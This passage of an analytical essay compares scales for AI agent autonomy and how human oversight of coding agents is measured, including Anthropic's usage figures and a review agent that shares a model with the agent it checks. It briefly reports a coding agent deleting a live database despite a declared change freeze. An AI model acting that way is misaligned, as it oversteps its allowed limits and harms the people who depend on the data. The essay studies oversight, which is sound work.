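On the user-role scale, deployment has a higher level than editing because a yes-or-no decision involves the developer less than discussing the plan does. The level correctly describes the developer's role, but it doesn't measure danger or safeguards, and a bad deployment can do far more damage than a bad edit.

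The two scales also use "level 4" to mean nearly opposite things. Feng and colleagues use it for an agent that asks before important steps, while Ghanem uses it for one that needs no approval to act and whose actions may go unreported.

If the company wanted a single label, it could call the whole agent level 3 on the user-role scale, because agents at that level also ask for approval. A buyer could infer from that label that the agent would consult its user sometimes, but a security officer couldn't learn from it that the agent reads every file unasked, nor could a customer learn that one click separates the agent from the public site. If the certifying body graded the agent's four actions separately, a certificate that the agent operated at level 3 "and no higher" would be wrong for three of them.

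Ghanem's limits can't be reduced to one label for the whole agent either, and aren't meant to be. They also show a fault in the company's arrangement, because consultation on the plan isn't enough when the agent changes the login system. A person also has to approve the finished code before it is added to the project. The user-role scale gives a change to login code and a change of font the same level if the developer's role is the same.

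In 2025, according to Ghanem, an agent on a commercial coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot. The company then separated test data from live data, improved its means of reversing changes and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The company could take these measures, which limit particular actions, without changing how independently the agent writes code.

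### Measuring autonomy from outside

The developer of the website agent can say what it was designed to do, but an outsider may have to judge its autonomy from its behaviour alone. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a measure for outsiders, such as a military unit that encounters an unknown drone.

The observer records the machine's actions in order and keeps those that appear in a table of human behaviour. A program calculates the edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn the machine's sequence into the human one. If people signal and then brake before a turn, a car that brakes first differs by one swap. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1 on an SAE-style scale, scores from 2 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on. The result is a minimum, because a machine may have abilities it didn't use.

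This measure nearly equates autonomy with unusual behaviour. A lost driver who keeps circling the same streets could score higher than software that drives like an ordinary motorist. The method also can't detect whether a person approved each action before the machine took it.

An earlier measure by Meakin, which Pittman describes, does count people's interventions. It subtracts them from the number of changes the machine makes to its surroundings, then divides by the number of changes. A coding agent that made 40 changes with 4 interventions would score 0.9 before any scaling. But a single click and an hour spent rewriting the agent's plan would each count as one intervention.

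Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level of autonomy with a person on standby. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass rate, the person helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level.

This procedure does not fit well with the paper's definition of autonomy as a design decision. An agent that has no way to receive help and often fails is level 5, because its user is an observer, but it can't pass the first round. An agent designed to consult people could pass alone and be rated 5 if it carries on sensibly when nobody answers its questions. The test is better for measuring how much help an agent needs than for identifying its user's role.

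### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can use its own records to study agents in use. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file.

| What Anthropic measured | How it got the figure | Result | What the figure leaves out about people |
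|---|---|---|---|
| How long Claude Code works before it stops | Usage records | The median is about 45 seconds; the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | Whether anyone was watching |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action go ahead automatically | Usage records | About 20% among newer users and over 40% by a user's 750th session | Whether those who approved actions by hand read them first |
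| How often users interrupt | Usage records | 5% of turns for people with about 10 sessions, and about 9% for experienced users | Whether they caught a mistake |
| Human involvement in tool calls | Claude's judgement | 73% appear to have a person in the loop | What the person did |
| Risk and autonomy of tool calls | Claude's ratings from 1 to 10 | Most have low risk, while autonomy varies widely | Any review that happens later, outside Claude's view |

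The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers from this that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Users may also have gained trust or attempted larger projects, and the product improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

Experienced users approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just be people adjusting their settings.

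On the most complex tasks in the records, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%).

Claude's ratings need more caution than the time records because a model is judging the work of agents built on the same company's models. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't read the underlying conversations. When it checked the method on data it could inspect, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Some of the riskiest actions also appeared to be security tests. Anthropic says the scores are useful for comparing actions but aren't precise measurements.

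At Anthropic, from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two figures are more informative together, since fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention. But they don't measure how well the engineers understood the code they accepted, or whether they could have repaired it themselves.

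In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". This share comes closer to measuring who directs a project than the length of a turn does. On the user-role scale, though, an agent could be leading while its user was a consultant, an approver or an observer. A rise in the share therefore can't, by itself, show whether researchers were still shaping the experiments or only approving them, or whether they had time to examine the results.

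### One user, one agent, one role

Scales based on the user's role partly address the old complaint that levels direct attention to the machine. A team that chooses level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale has to think about what the user will approve. Feng and colleagues also list design problems at each level, such as how to hand over a task at level 2 and how to prevent careless approvals at level 4. But a level still describes only the relationship between an agent and whoever made the request.

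The website also involves a colleague who reviews the code, an engineer who gets a call at night if the site fails, and a manager who answers for the damage. A developer could be a well-informed approver of a change that the engineer has never heard of. Ghanem deals with this better by separating three human roles: an operator who approves actions, a supervisor who sets limits and can stop the agent, and an owner who answers for the result.

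Ghanem also sets conditions for a useful approval. The person needs enough time, must be able to do the task unaided, and should record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Companies can test whether people are checking by planting faults or by comparing people's rejection rate with the agent's error rate. If 2% of an agent's deployments are faulty and a developer has approved 500 in a row, about ten faulty ones have probably gone through.

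Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so that their scale can cover groups of agents. If the coding agent asks a second agent to run the tests, the coding agent is the second one's user. A level 4 label therefore means that an agent has an approver, but the approver may be another AI. Feng and colleagues suggest mixing levels within a group, because agents that all wait for instructions would do nothing and agents that all act alone would be hard to steer. The label for each agent still doesn't show where in the group a person can step in.

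Using one agent to check another may also provide less protection than it seems. Suppose a coding agent puts a flaw in 10% of its changes, and a reviewing agent misses 20% of flaws from other sources. If their mistakes were independent, 2% of changes would contain a flaw that got past review. But if the two agents share a model, the reviewer might miss 60% of the coding agent's flaws, and 6% of changes would contain a flaw that got past review. Ghanem measures the problem by dividing the actual rate by the rate expected if the mistakes were independent, which gives 3 here.

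Ghanem cites some evidence for this concern. In a 2026 experiment, Ron and colleagues had coding agents write 48 versions of a program from the same specification and found that many failed in the same places. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped even though the errors were not independent. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and nobody has measured the effect across agents that write, defend and test the same software.

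The fixed user role is the part of the framework that least fits the evidence of how people use agents. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, while Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. One person might approve each edit a coding agent makes, while another lets the same agent edit without approval. A certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool, but it would remain valid if the user started approving requests without reading them.

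An agent can also take control from its user. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels for vehicles to agents that sometimes refuse an instruction, using a guide dog as a model. A dog that won't cross in front of a car is disobeying at level 2. When it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, it briefly takes over, which is level 3. The same dog can act at both levels on one walk. The user-role scale includes users who take over from agents, but has no level for an agent that takes over from its user.

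Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do, how to instruct them and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, a problem the researchers called "prompt gambling". Clearer labels might help, but an agent would address the confusion more directly by stating its next step and what it needs from the user.

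Anthropic advises regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. The company sells agents, so it benefits from lighter requirements, but Ghanem reaches a similar view from research on how people monitor machines. Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes many actions, checking a sample of them within firm limits will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. An experiment could refute this by showing that approvers catch the same share of errors as requests increase.
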